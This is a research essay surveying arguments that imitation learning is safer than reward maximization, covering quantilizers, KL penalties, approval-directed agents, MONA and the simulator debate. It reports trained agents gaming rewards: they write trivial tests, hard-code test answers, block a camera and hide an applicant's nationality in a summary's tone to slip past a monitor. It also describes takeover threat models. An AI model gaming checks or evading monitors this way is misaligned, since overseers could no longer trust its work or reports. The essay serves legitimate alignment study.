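# Why alignment researchers argued that imitation-based AI is safer than reward-maximizing agents

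## Why maximizers looked dangerous, and Taylor's quantilizers as an alternative

To train an AI system by imitation learning, developers record what people did or wrote in many situations and adjust the system until it gives those actions high probability. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, a scoring rule assigns a reward to each, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have argued that imitation learning is safer. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano, the pseudonymous writer janus, and Nora Belrose with Quintin Pope each defended a version of this argument, and the versions differ a good deal in how much they depend on imitation itself.

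Imitation training gives credit only for actions that some person took, while reward training gives credit to anything that scores well, including strategies the designers never thought of. This is a risk because in practice the score is a proxy objective, a measurable approximation of what the designers want. A strong search tends to find strategies that score well without achieving what they want, which researchers call specification gaming. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to hit a single boost, and simulated creatures, selected for walking speed, that grew large legs and fell over.

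A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so a capable maximizer has reason to pursue them as instrumental goals. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that behavior that makes long-term reward nearly certain must include control over threats to the agent's own hardware, and that people are among those threats.

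Current language models combine imitation with reward maximization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, then refine it in post-training, partly by reinforcement learning. How much of imitation's safety remains after post-training is therefore a practical question, and Taylor addressed an abstract form of it in 2015.

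### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her proposal uses a base distribution, a utility function and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives the probabilities with which a trusted source, usually a human, would take each available action. The utility function is the flawed proxy. A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until together they make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and then picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, uses the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market in the process, while a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the best 1 percent of what a human trader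 might have done.

The safety property follows in a few lines. The actions that survive the cut have total base probability q, so to make their probabilities add up to one the agent divides each by q. Actions below the cut get zero, and an action that straddles the cut gets only what is left over. Hence, for every action a,

P(a) ≤ base(a) / q.

Now let c be any cost function at all, provided costs are never negative. It can stand for every harm the designers forgot to mention. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

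expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the human it draws on, and with q at 0.01, at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows the cost function c, which makes the scheme attractive because the dangerous costs are assumed to be the ones nobody wrote down.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this constraint. Suppose a strategy took some action a with probability greater than base(a)/q. Under a cost function that puts all the harm on that action, the strategy's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base distribution's. A strategy that meets the constraint for every cost function must therefore stay within the cap on every action. The quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible under that cap by giving the top-ranked action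 as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. At q = 1 the agent samples from the base distribution, which is pure imitation. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the human has some chance of taking.

### Repeated decisions and hidden costs

If a human would choose some catastrophic action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would choose it at most one time in ten thousand. The probability gets that high only if the action ranks in the top 1 percent by score, but actions that game the proxy are likely to rank there. That risk is tolerable for a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, which an agent acting once a minute would make in a week, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to as much as 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent for pure imitation.

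That arithmetic treats each decision's harm as separate from the rest. Taylor showed that the risk can be greater when harm depends on several decisions together. Suppose an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can treat the pair as one decision and sample from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It can also treat each game separately, so that both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. Now suppose hidden harm occurs only when both numbers are in that range. This happens one time in 64 under the base distribution, one time in 8 with the joint quantilizer, and every time with the separate quantilizers. Expected harm is therefore 8 times the base distribution's for the joint choice and 64 times for the separate ones, although q is the same.

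In her more vivid example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer logs each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million entries, happens to run the log as software. No single trade is unusual, but together they could form the source code of a hostile AI. Taylor did not expect a quantilizer to do this, but the example shows that assessing harm minute by minute and adding it up can miss nearly all of it.

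The obvious fix is to quantilize once, over whole courses of action, so that the factor 1/q covers everything the agent ever does. This restores the bound but loses much of the benefit, because choosing from the top 1 percent of human courses of action provides fewer than seven bits of selection for the entire run.

Taylor's second reservation was about the base distribution itself. Ordinary human actions may have enormous consequences through chains of accident, some very good and some very bad, which roughly cancel for a human who cannot foresee them. The expected harm, counted without the benefits, is then already huge. The quantilizer may multiply that harm by up to 1/q, and the bound does not guarantee that the offsetting benefits will remain.

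*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, raises more practical doubts. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, or how anyone would estimate its expected error. Lowering q also seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A similar problem occurs in best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n candidate answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a broad class of such methods, true quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)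 reports the same problem in models that control robots, where a larger n increasingly favors candidates with over-optimistic scores. Softer selection brought only a modest improvement there.

An agent content with a good-enough result might still build a maximizer to obtain it. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this, because delegating to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under the base distribution and so would stay rare. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can hold. The cap applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action, but human engineers often write optimizing software, so the act may not be bizarre for an agent that does engineering work.

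A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical study of when agents seek power, includes quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution over outcomes. These agents pick at random, as Taylor's do, but their base distribution isn't based on human behavior, and a cap of 1/q on departures from a reckless base distribution gives little protection.

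### Carey's theorems and experiments

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, asked when the guarantee is useful. He split the designers' true goal into an explicit part, which the agent receives as its score, and an unstated part, which it must learn from human demonstrations. The demonstrations need to be adequate, meaning that their average loss on the unstated part is at most some value k.

If the unstated part can only subtract from the score, Taylor's result still holds. The quantilizer is guaranteed at least its expected explicit score minus k/q, and no other method has a better guarantee. If the unstated part can add without limit but subtract only a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximization or pure imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from something in between. If it is unbounded in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

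The proof of that last theorem is short. To differ from the demonstrations, a strategy must take some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action carries a huge hidden loss and the second a matching hidden benefit, the human average stays acceptable while the strategy's average can be arbitrarily low. This formalizes Taylor's worry about ordinary actions. The unbounded case seems more realistic for an AI acting in the open world, where actions have long chains of consequences. A narrow task with limited upside may fit her assumptions better.

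Carey then built three small test environments by giving standard ones a faulty score. The real aim in Mountain Car is to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line quickly. In Hopper, it is to keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward, and in Video Pinball, it is to score well without using a known trick that traps the ball. The quantilizers learned by copying the human runs that ranked highest on the faulty score.

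| Environment | Faulty score | What the reward maximizer did | Human trajectories | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill, away from the finish | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell | 3,835 | Substantially better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

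Quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true goal in all three environments. They beat plain imitation only in Hopper, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. The theory also suggested that they would do best in Video Pinball. It gave a guarantee only there, because the unstated part of the goal could only lower the score. They did best in Hopper instead, because the human runs that scored well on lean were also better runs. These are toy problems with few demonstrations (the top tenth of 380 pinball games is 38 games), and they give only weak support for quantilizing over simple imitation.

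### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models mostly used a KL penalty instead of quantilizers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective for training on human ratings as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, often the one produced by imitation. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own choices, of the logarithm of each choice's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

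The penalty resembles the quantilizer's cap. Because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times likelier, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. But a KL limit restricts only an average, not each action, so an agent allowed 14 nats can take a one-in-a-million action with certainty. The resemblance is closer for pass/fail rewards. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks, the ideal solution approaches the base model restricted to answers that pass, with each one's probability divided by the base model's pass rate. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate. Real networks cannot represent this ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that training with a small β pushes them toward a few passing answers instead.

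Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can also fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the result is a warning about future reward sources.

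Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued that the penalty, which keeps the agent close to a reference model that imitates humans, does not keep it close to the humans themselves. The first reason is the direction in which divergence is measured during imitation training. This training ensures that the imitator gives a fair probability to whatever people do, but provides much weaker assurance that it gives a negligible probability to what they would never do. Suppose humans never take some action and the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a tiny probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the humans.

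Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent can exploit this gap. It concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the human record so far, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts whatever earns near-maximal reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. The variant's program is only slightly longer, so it keeps a definite share of the weight. If the extra code took 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million, and an agent that waited for the event and then switched to maximizing would incur a one-time penalty of about 14 nats for the rest of its life. The bound does not depend on how safe the humans are. More human data barely helps, because the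 complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an openly available language model, play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Mixtral without this training served as the imitator. They held the teacher's total divergence from the imitator to a fixed 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation, a firmer limit than the usual penalty.

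The trained teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once silence is established, Mixtral readily predicts that it will continue. The 20-nat teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, then collected reward with almost no further divergence. It even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty turns. The 10-nat teacher did the same less reliably. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the four researchers doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in that large a share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behavior than its budget suggested. GPT-3.5, comparing transcripts in pairs, preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time. Lengthening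 the conversation on the same total budget did not weaken the effect, so a low divergence per token is weak evidence that an agent will stay close to human behavior.

It is debatable how far these results apply. The theorem is about an imitator nobody can build, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. In the forum discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that an agent able to extrapolate reward to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The reply was that reward can be extrapolated further, because a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the intermediate steps as things a person might do. That seems right, and it is also why people want reward training.

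Practice has since moved away from the setup they criticized. In their abstract, they describe all cutting-edge language models as tied to a predictive base model by a KL penalty. Some recent methods for training reasoning, such as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), set the weight of this penalty to zero. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the penalty out by default after trying four weights, none of which stopped a model from gaming a learned judge.

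Cohen and his co-authors propose changing the imitator. Theirs gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about human behavior, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, this imitator never rates an action as more likely than the real human would, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as a limit on divergence from the human. They summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose another way to make an agent cautious. Their agent allows for the possibility of a very large negative reward, which makes it wary of novel schemes once it is doing well.

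None of this counts against imitation without a reward stage. Two of the four researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction.

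## Christiano's approval-directed agents and his proposals for imitating humans

Taylor's quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from human behavior while it pursues a flawed score. Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed changing what the agent scores. *Approval directed agents*, an essay he posted in December 2014, describes a human overseer named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

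This procedure still maximizes, but it ranks each action by Hugh's judgment of it, while an ordinary maximizer ranks actions by their outcomes. A strong chess program plays a winning move even if no human can see why it wins, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh thinks is best. Likewise, Arthur has reason to acquire money or computing power only when Hugh would rate doing so highly.

Any safety Arthur has comes from Hugh's judgment rather than from imitation, because Hugh can approve of an action that no person has ever taken.

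Christiano accepted that under this design the agent, Arthur, can decide only as well as the less capable of himself and his human overseer, Hugh, but he thought this limit would matter less than it seems. Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also judge very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and many approved small steps may add up to play far better than his own. Finally, an agent that works well can help to oversee a stronger successor.

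### Graceful failure and the bridge

If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after only a superficial look, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices. Christiano considers an agent with a slightly wrong goal worse, because it works against its users and has a motive to hide the problem.

He also wanted to avoid locking in early mistakes. A goal-directed AI might never correct a wrong goal, a bad decision theory, or bad starting assumptions about the world on its own. Arthur needs no such commitments in advance. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would approve of then, which can include changing its own design or even its overseer. But Hugh might approve of handing oversight to someone worse and have no way to take it back.

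Much depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the expected ratings are

crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and Arthur crosses, running a 1 percent risk of disaster to avoid a delay. One remedy is for Hugh to penalize a fatal crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If, say, he rates waiting at 0.995 whether or not the bridge would hold, waiting beats crossing by 0.995 to 0.99. That margin is thin. Arthur must predict ratings to within a fraction of a hundredth, and rarer disasters demand still finer predictions.

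Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. This avoids the fine margins but requires Hugh to understand what Arthur knows. Christiano recommended using both remedies. He added that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur knows the answer. Arthur would then also ask when it only thinks it knows.

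### Goals inside the agent

Christiano named three main concerns about approval-directed agents. They might be less useful than goal-directed agents unless the overseer is extremely powerful, and it might be impossible to define approval from examples alone. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third concern, which he thought was probably the most important, was that it might be impossible to build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior arising inside it. To predict the overseer's ratings, the agent has to decide which calculations to run, and it may choose them because they serve the goal of predicting well.

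Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to the agent's reasoning, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Such an agent would not search for actions that Hugh overrates, since Hugh would not approve of the search. But Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as easily as an action, so this may only move the errors from Arthur's actions to Arthur's reasoning.

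The concern is more serious if developers find the agent by searching through many candidates and keeping those that behave well. An agent that earned high approval in tests may still pursue a different goal, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction but did not make them pursue it reliably. In 2014 Christiano doubted that such a search could produce approval-directed agents. He later decided that it probably could, even with gradient descent, the method used to train current language models, and he made this case his main research priority.

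### Copying a human with different abilities

Pure imitation does not rank actions at all. Christiano's *How common is imitation?* (2016) points out that much of machine learning already worked this way, with translation systems copying translators and speech systems copying transcribers. In *Against mimicry* he considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its great advantage is that it would scheme to take over the world only if its user would.

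Christiano thought the obvious objections to imitation had answers. A person can't be in the machine's situation, but they can operate the machine by remote control. If the person is bad at the task, AI tools can help them, and the machine can learn to copy the person and the tools together. The serious problem arises when the machine lacks an ability that the human has.

Suppose a human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, knocking the pile over the other 5 percent. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over exactly as the human does. The robot would then imitate the human best by knocking the pile over every time, since that matches the human's behavior 5 percent of the time and stacking slowly never matches it. Minimizing KL divergence from the human leads to the same result. The divergence is about 3 nats if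 the robot always fails, but infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the human never does.

The designers want slow, successful stacking, which the human never does. Christiano concluded that the copycat's guarantee can't be had in any rich domain, and that nobody should want literal imitation anyway. He thought the sensible fallback was to maximize something again, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior.

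His next proposal, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, has the human adapt to the machine. A third character, an AI evaluator called Eva, sees a piece of work and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds, giving Arthur a success it could copy. Only Hugh aims at a result in the world, and Arthur has reason to avoid any catastrophic action that Eva can recognize, because it would give Arthur away.

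The scheme is limited because Arthur learns only what both players can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can move without revealing which one it is, so Arthur learns nothing. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests giving Hugh AI help to conceal which player he is, such as an avatar that moves to a point he specifies, so that the motion doesn't look distinctively human.

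### Iterated amplification and Yudkowsky's objection

An agent that copies an unaided human ends up at or below roughly human ability. Christiano's plan for going further, iterated amplification, starts with a human H and a simple agent A₀. The human works on problems with the help of many copies of the agent, and this team can do more than either alone. Developers then train a new agent to do quickly what the team does slowly. They give copies of the new agent to the human and repeat:

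Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares each round to two steps forward and one step back, because the new agent is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team it learned from. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

In iterated amplification, imitation mainly gets each new agent started, and the FAQ calls it a common misconception that the process relies on imitation alone. Most of the assurance comes from reward training, in which the stronger team questions the agent about its reasoning and penalizes anything subversive. Thorough audits take substantial resources, so they are random and rare, and the penalties are harsh. The FAQ concedes that an agent's explanations are not guaranteed to match its reasoning. Iterated amplification is therefore closer to approval direction than to imitation, and its safety depends on how well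 the overseers can see what the agent is doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the best-known critique in 2018. He granted that an exact copy of a decent person would be as safe as that person, and considered this a real way around the usual dangers of reward training. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Rewarding an AI for writing programs that solve cubes does not rule out hidden behavior like this, but an exact copy of an honest programmer would not add it.

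He doubted that this protection would survive inexact copying. A copy that differs from the original only in being slightly less intelligent keeps the protection, but a copy that human inspectors cannot tell from the original may not, since it could contain any harm they cannot detect. Exact imitation can also take more ability than outperforming the original. For example, a Go program that passes for a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him. The imitator would then have to be a very powerful system already, and developers would need some independent reason to trust it.

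Yudkowsky's other main point was that a team may not share the good intentions of its members. If thousands of helpers each work for a day and pass messages along, together they might carry out engineering that none of them understands, so none could tell whether it served a good purpose.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not need it. He wanted imperfect copies that could be much less competent than people without starting to optimize for anything harmful. A stronger overseer would inspect their reasoning, and other techniques would guard against rare, extreme failures. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky could show that either of these was impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed. He also thought that a team whose members each had little time could still converge on good answers, and he proposed testing this by experiment.

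Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the safety property would survive many rounds. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance of losing it, the property would survive 100 rounds only about 37 percent of the time. Christiano hoped that errors would shrink instead. He aimed for corrigibility, by which he roughly meant that an agent tries to help its overseer and is very cautious about whether it is succeeding. He thought a sufficiently cautious agent would want to become more cautious and would help correct its own flaws. Yudkowsky considered deference unnatural for a capable mind and expected it to break down as intelligence grew. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would scale smoothly with AI's abilities at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

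Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive against a safety case that relies on repeated imitation alone, but less so against the full plan, whose success depends on oversight.

### MONA, a test of far-sighted approval

Part of the approval idea has since had an experimental test at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents by "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" and credited Christiano's essay with a similar target. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA uses the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

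ordinary: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now.

The overseer may consider an action's long-term effects, but training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. An agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that would raise its reward several steps later, even if the overseer could not have spotted the trick.

Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them, so it scored well on the measured reward and badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model, which had the same rewards available at each step, scored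 lower on the measured reward but higher on the separate tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers designed the task so that cash flow gave the right answer 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, though a monitor found practically no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70 percent, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

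The third environment was a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

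Another result from Farquhar and colleagues illustrates Christiano's distinction between judging actions and judging outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy without the monitor detecting it. Approval has to reflect how good an action looks in advance, and the more it depends on what happens afterward, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the grid experiment, examines how to construct approval, a question the original work left open.

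The method reduces performance. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move because no overseer would have approved of it. The DeepMind researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought monitoring could still handle.

A theorem in the MONA paper shows that the method can improve on imitation. If approval equals the reward an expert would earn from the next state onward, the MONA agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert, while a perfect imitator earns exactly as much. But the theorem is about measured reward, which may be flawed, and the approval signal it assumes is close to the one that failed in the loan task.

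MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In some runs, the model wrote code that listed the expected answer for each test. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, which may severely restrict a very capable agent. In a companion post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA's training would not reward this, but would not rule it out either, so Christiano's third concern, about goals that arise inside the agent, remains open.

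## Janus's "Simulators" and the dispute over whether a text predictor can have goals

Christiano's copycat imitates a single user, but language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible aims, so it isn't obvious whom a model imitates or whether it takes on any of their goals. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", janus distinguished the trained predictor (the simulator) from the characters and processes that appear in the text it generates (the simulacra). People tend to conflate the two.

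When a language model continues a story in which a detective hunts for a stolen letter and a thief tries to keep it hidden, the same network writes both characters. Their goals conflict, but the network produces whatever would plausibly come next for each of them, so the detective may overlook the letter if stories like this one usually go that way. A network biased toward the detective would make its thieves too careless, and would therefore predict real detective stories less well.

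Janus compares the predictor to the laws of physics. These govern everything a student does during an exam, but a failed exam reflects the student's knowledge rather than a limitation of physics. Whether "the model" has goals is similarly ambiguous, because a character it simulates can have goals even if the predictor has none.

### Why pretraining does not reward outcomes

In pretraining, the model reads a passage of human text and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Developers adjust the network to reduce

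loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding text).

A model that gave the actual token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 5 percent has a loss of 3.0. Average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. If passages of a certain kind continue with "left" 70 percent of the time and "right" 30 percent, the best prediction is those same probabilities, whereas an agent rewarded for each correct guess would guess "left" every time.

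During pretraining, each passage comes from the dataset, whatever the model predicted for the previous one, and tokens sampled from the model are never added to the passage. Training therefore strengthens a computation only if it improves predictions of the existing text, even if it would also make future text easier to predict. Janus argues that because pretraining never scores an output by its consequences, it does not encourage a model to prefer simpler text, more computing power or protection from being switched off, though one might expect a text predictor to have these preferences.

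In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first learns from how well its images pass as real, so it does better by avoiding whatever it draws badly. Janus mentions a GAN that drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. A text predictor in pretraining can't avoid hard passages this way, because it doesn't choose what it has to predict.

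Janus acknowledges two limits to the argument. What the network computes for an early token can feed into its predictions of later ones, so training favors some looking ahead within a passage. The argument also assumes that the network has really learned to predict, and Janus leaves open whether training might instead produce a network with some other goal that happens to predict well.

This property doesn't depend on the people in the data being decent, unlike the safety of a quantilizer or a copycat. A model pretrained entirely on murderers' letters would have no more reason to prefer one outcome over another than a model pretrained on cookbooks, although the characters it simulated would be much less decent.

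### What the simulator account leaves dangerous

Janus did not conclude that text predictors are safe to use. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own. A capable model given the wrong prompt could therefore generate a capable and hostile agent. If someone let that agent's output control a bank account or a laboratory, it could harm people even though the underlying network had no goal of its own.

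"Simulators" also argues that a predictor can become more capable than the people it learned from, because it can combine general rules learned from many examples in ways that no example did. Janus cites the Decision Transformer, which can generate strong sequences of actions even after learning from random ones. Some readers nevertheless took "simulator" to mean that language models could never exceed human performance. Others took it to mean that the network works by running a copy of the writer's mind, but the essay describes how the text behaves, with little about the mechanism that produces it.

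### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objected to the idea that such models are imitators or simulators. One example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, a scientist writes down an experiment's result after seeing it, while the model has to predict the result from the description of the method.

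A model trained on text also learns to predict people's mistakes, which takes knowledge that the person making them lacks. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so well that she guesses which mistakes they will make. She reproduces the mistakes without being as error-prone as her character. Because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, he would be surprised if training produced a system that thinks as humans do.

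Readers in the forum discussion pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument is about the training task, while his title makes a claim about the trained system. They seem right. His examples show that the pressure toward greater ability doesn't stop at the human level, but not how far training gets, and he says himself that GPT won't factor large numbers. Nor do the examples refute janus, who had already rejected a human ceiling. The argument is a stronger objection to inferring humanlike motives from humanlike text, because the system may have quite different motives from the character it plays.

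A related mistake is to infer from a system's training task that it can't have goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts their next sensation. People still have goals. Janus's argument avoids this mistake only because it relies on a more specific premise, that pretraining never scores an output's effects.

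### When outputs become training data

Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, question the assumption that a model's outputs don't affect what it later has to predict. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism can reduce its prediction errors by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the world match them. Language models seem to do only the first. But people post models' output on web pages, carry out plans the models suggest and pick up their ways of explaining things, and some of this ends up in the text that developers use to train the next model.

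Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in blogs and papers. The next training run strengthens a computation that produces the same explanation because it predicts those blogs and papers well, which is partly a result of the model's earlier output spreading through the world. Kulveit and rosehadshar stress that none of this requires the model to want anything.

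*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) describes the loop between a language model's actions and its perception of their results as still open, because developers trained models only occasionally and on old data. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* likewise concludes that language models lack a tight link between the two. Continuous training or live internet access could tighten it. The 2023 post predicts, in a part labeled speculative, that models would then become more aware of themselves and pull the world toward their own predictions. Janus, commenting on the post, agreed with its translation of the simulator idea into active inference terms.

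The loop weakens janus's premise, but less than it may seem. Within one training run, the dataset is fixed and the network is still trained only to predict it. Across several runs, the loop favors whatever text people chose to repeat, which could change what models say without giving any of them a plan. The problem is stronger when developers sample outputs and reward them directly, as they do in much post-training.

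### Cohen and Hutter's defense of pure imitation

Janus left open whether a network could predict well while having a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter address this question in a careful defense of pure imitation, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They first argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person, and a system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of one.

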